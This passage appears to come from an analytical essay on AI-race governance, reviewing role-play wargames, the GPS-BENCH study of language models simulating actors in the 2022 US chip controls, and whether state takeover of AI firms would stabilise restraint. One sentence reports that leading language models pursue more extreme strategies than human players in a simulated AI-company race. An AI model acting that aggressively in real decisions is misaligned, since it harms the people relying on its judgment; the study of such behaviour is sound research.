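Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly. In those that did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one party cheated. That suggests a breach rate far above one in six. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report separately how often states and companies cheated, and the games last only a few turns. Players who know the game is about to end have little reason to fear punishment, so real agreements might last longer.

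In the games, company teams spent much of their time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, then cut corners as the race tightened. No team in any game delayed its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered that choice.

These are the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from groups already interested in AI, and many were working in, or training for, AI development or governance. Some of the differences between countries come from the facilitators' own rulings. For example, when an American team tried to nationalise a company, it could face an additional test representing opposition in Congress or the courts. The finding that nationalisation is easier in China is therefore partly an assumption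 of the game. The secret dealings of American companies are better evidence because players chose them.

### Actors played by language models

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) used AI language models as the players in *GPS-BENCH*. In one case study, 13 actors responded to the American chip controls of October 2022. They included the US and Chinese governments, chipmakers and AI developers from both countries, TSMC, foreign equipment makers, the European Union, India and Taiwan. Each actor had a profile based on its public record, such as past positions and lobbying.

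The actors argued for ten rounds and hardly ever changed their minds. With one language model they changed position once in 370 opportunities, and with another 13 times in 390. Their positions followed their interests more than their nationality:

- The two American political actors wanted to expand the controls.
- Chipmakers and AI developers in both countries wanted looser, more carefully set limits, as did the equipment makers, TSMC, the EU and India.
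- China's government and Taiwan preferred to keep the controls. The first saw a reason for self-reliance, and the second benefited from the world's continued need for its factories.

A model with one American player and one Chinese player would miss the shared interest of Nvidia and its Chinese customers.

But nationality mattered again when the actors had to commit to joint action. None of the 77 coalitions they formed over six rounds included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the researchers told each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Le and colleagues attribute this difference to the instruction and don't treat it as a finding about politics.

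The study also includes a small historical test, which the interaction fails. Acting alone, the simulated US executive proposed tightening the limits to cover the A800 and H800, the chips Nvidia had modified for China. After hearing from the chipmakers, it agreed to calibrate the limits instead. In October 2023 the real government tightened them to cover both chips, so the simulated lobbying made the prediction less accurate, although Nvidia later won looser rules.

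The wider benchmark is another reason for caution, because a single language model that considered all the actors together predicted whom a policy would help or harm better than separate models for each actor did. The single model scored 0.77 out of 1, while the separate models scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of communication. Both models in the chip study also had training data from after the 2022 controls, so they may have known how the real actors responded. Public records capture lobbying and lawsuits better than private bargaining, where a firm might secretly work against its government.

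Language models may also be poor substitutes for people in this setting. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models follow more extreme strategies than human players in a simplified race between AI companies. The division by interest is more believable than the exact coalition counts because it fits what Nvidia and its Chinese customers have sought.

### When the state takes control

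Governments can also change who the players are by taking closer control of AI companies. This possibility is one reason Patell and Guest focus on the US government. If AI becomes decisive for national security, a government will have more reason to direct its AI developers or take them over. The unitary-state assumption might then become more accurate just as the race becomes most dangerous. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours.

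Stopping a public service is much easier than controlling research inside a company, though. The Commerce Department knew that Fable was available because Anthropic had released it. Officials would have nothing obvious to act on if a model were kept secret inside a company, and this kind of hidden progress makes pacing hard to sustain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

Firms may also become harder to take over as AI grows more important. In *Intelligence Rising*, governments often tried to gain control late in the game. Chinese teams could nationalise their company, but American teams usually ended up in a partnership in which the company kept the final decision on deployment. The facilitators think American companies avoided stronger measures because they had become so rich and influential by then. Higher stakes give governments more reason to intervene, but may also give companies more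 power to resist. The games can't show which effect would be larger in reality.

Even a complete takeover might not make restraint more stable. In the repeated example, it could reduce e to zero by ending unauthorised breaches. But it would also end refusals, and a government that controlled all its developers might gain more from racing alone. If this raised the one-time payoff from 4 to 5, the discount factor would have to be at least two thirds, so restraint would fail at 0.6 even if no firm disobeyed.

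A takeover might still help if a rival already sees no difference between a government and its firms, because that rival will blame the government for every breach of an agreement on restraint, whoever committed it.

A government's own aims can also change, and taking over the firms would not prevent this. Patell and Guest warn that a promise of restraint may lose credibility because different people can later take office. The role-play facilitators found that after simulated American elections, a new president from the other party often abandoned the previous strategy.
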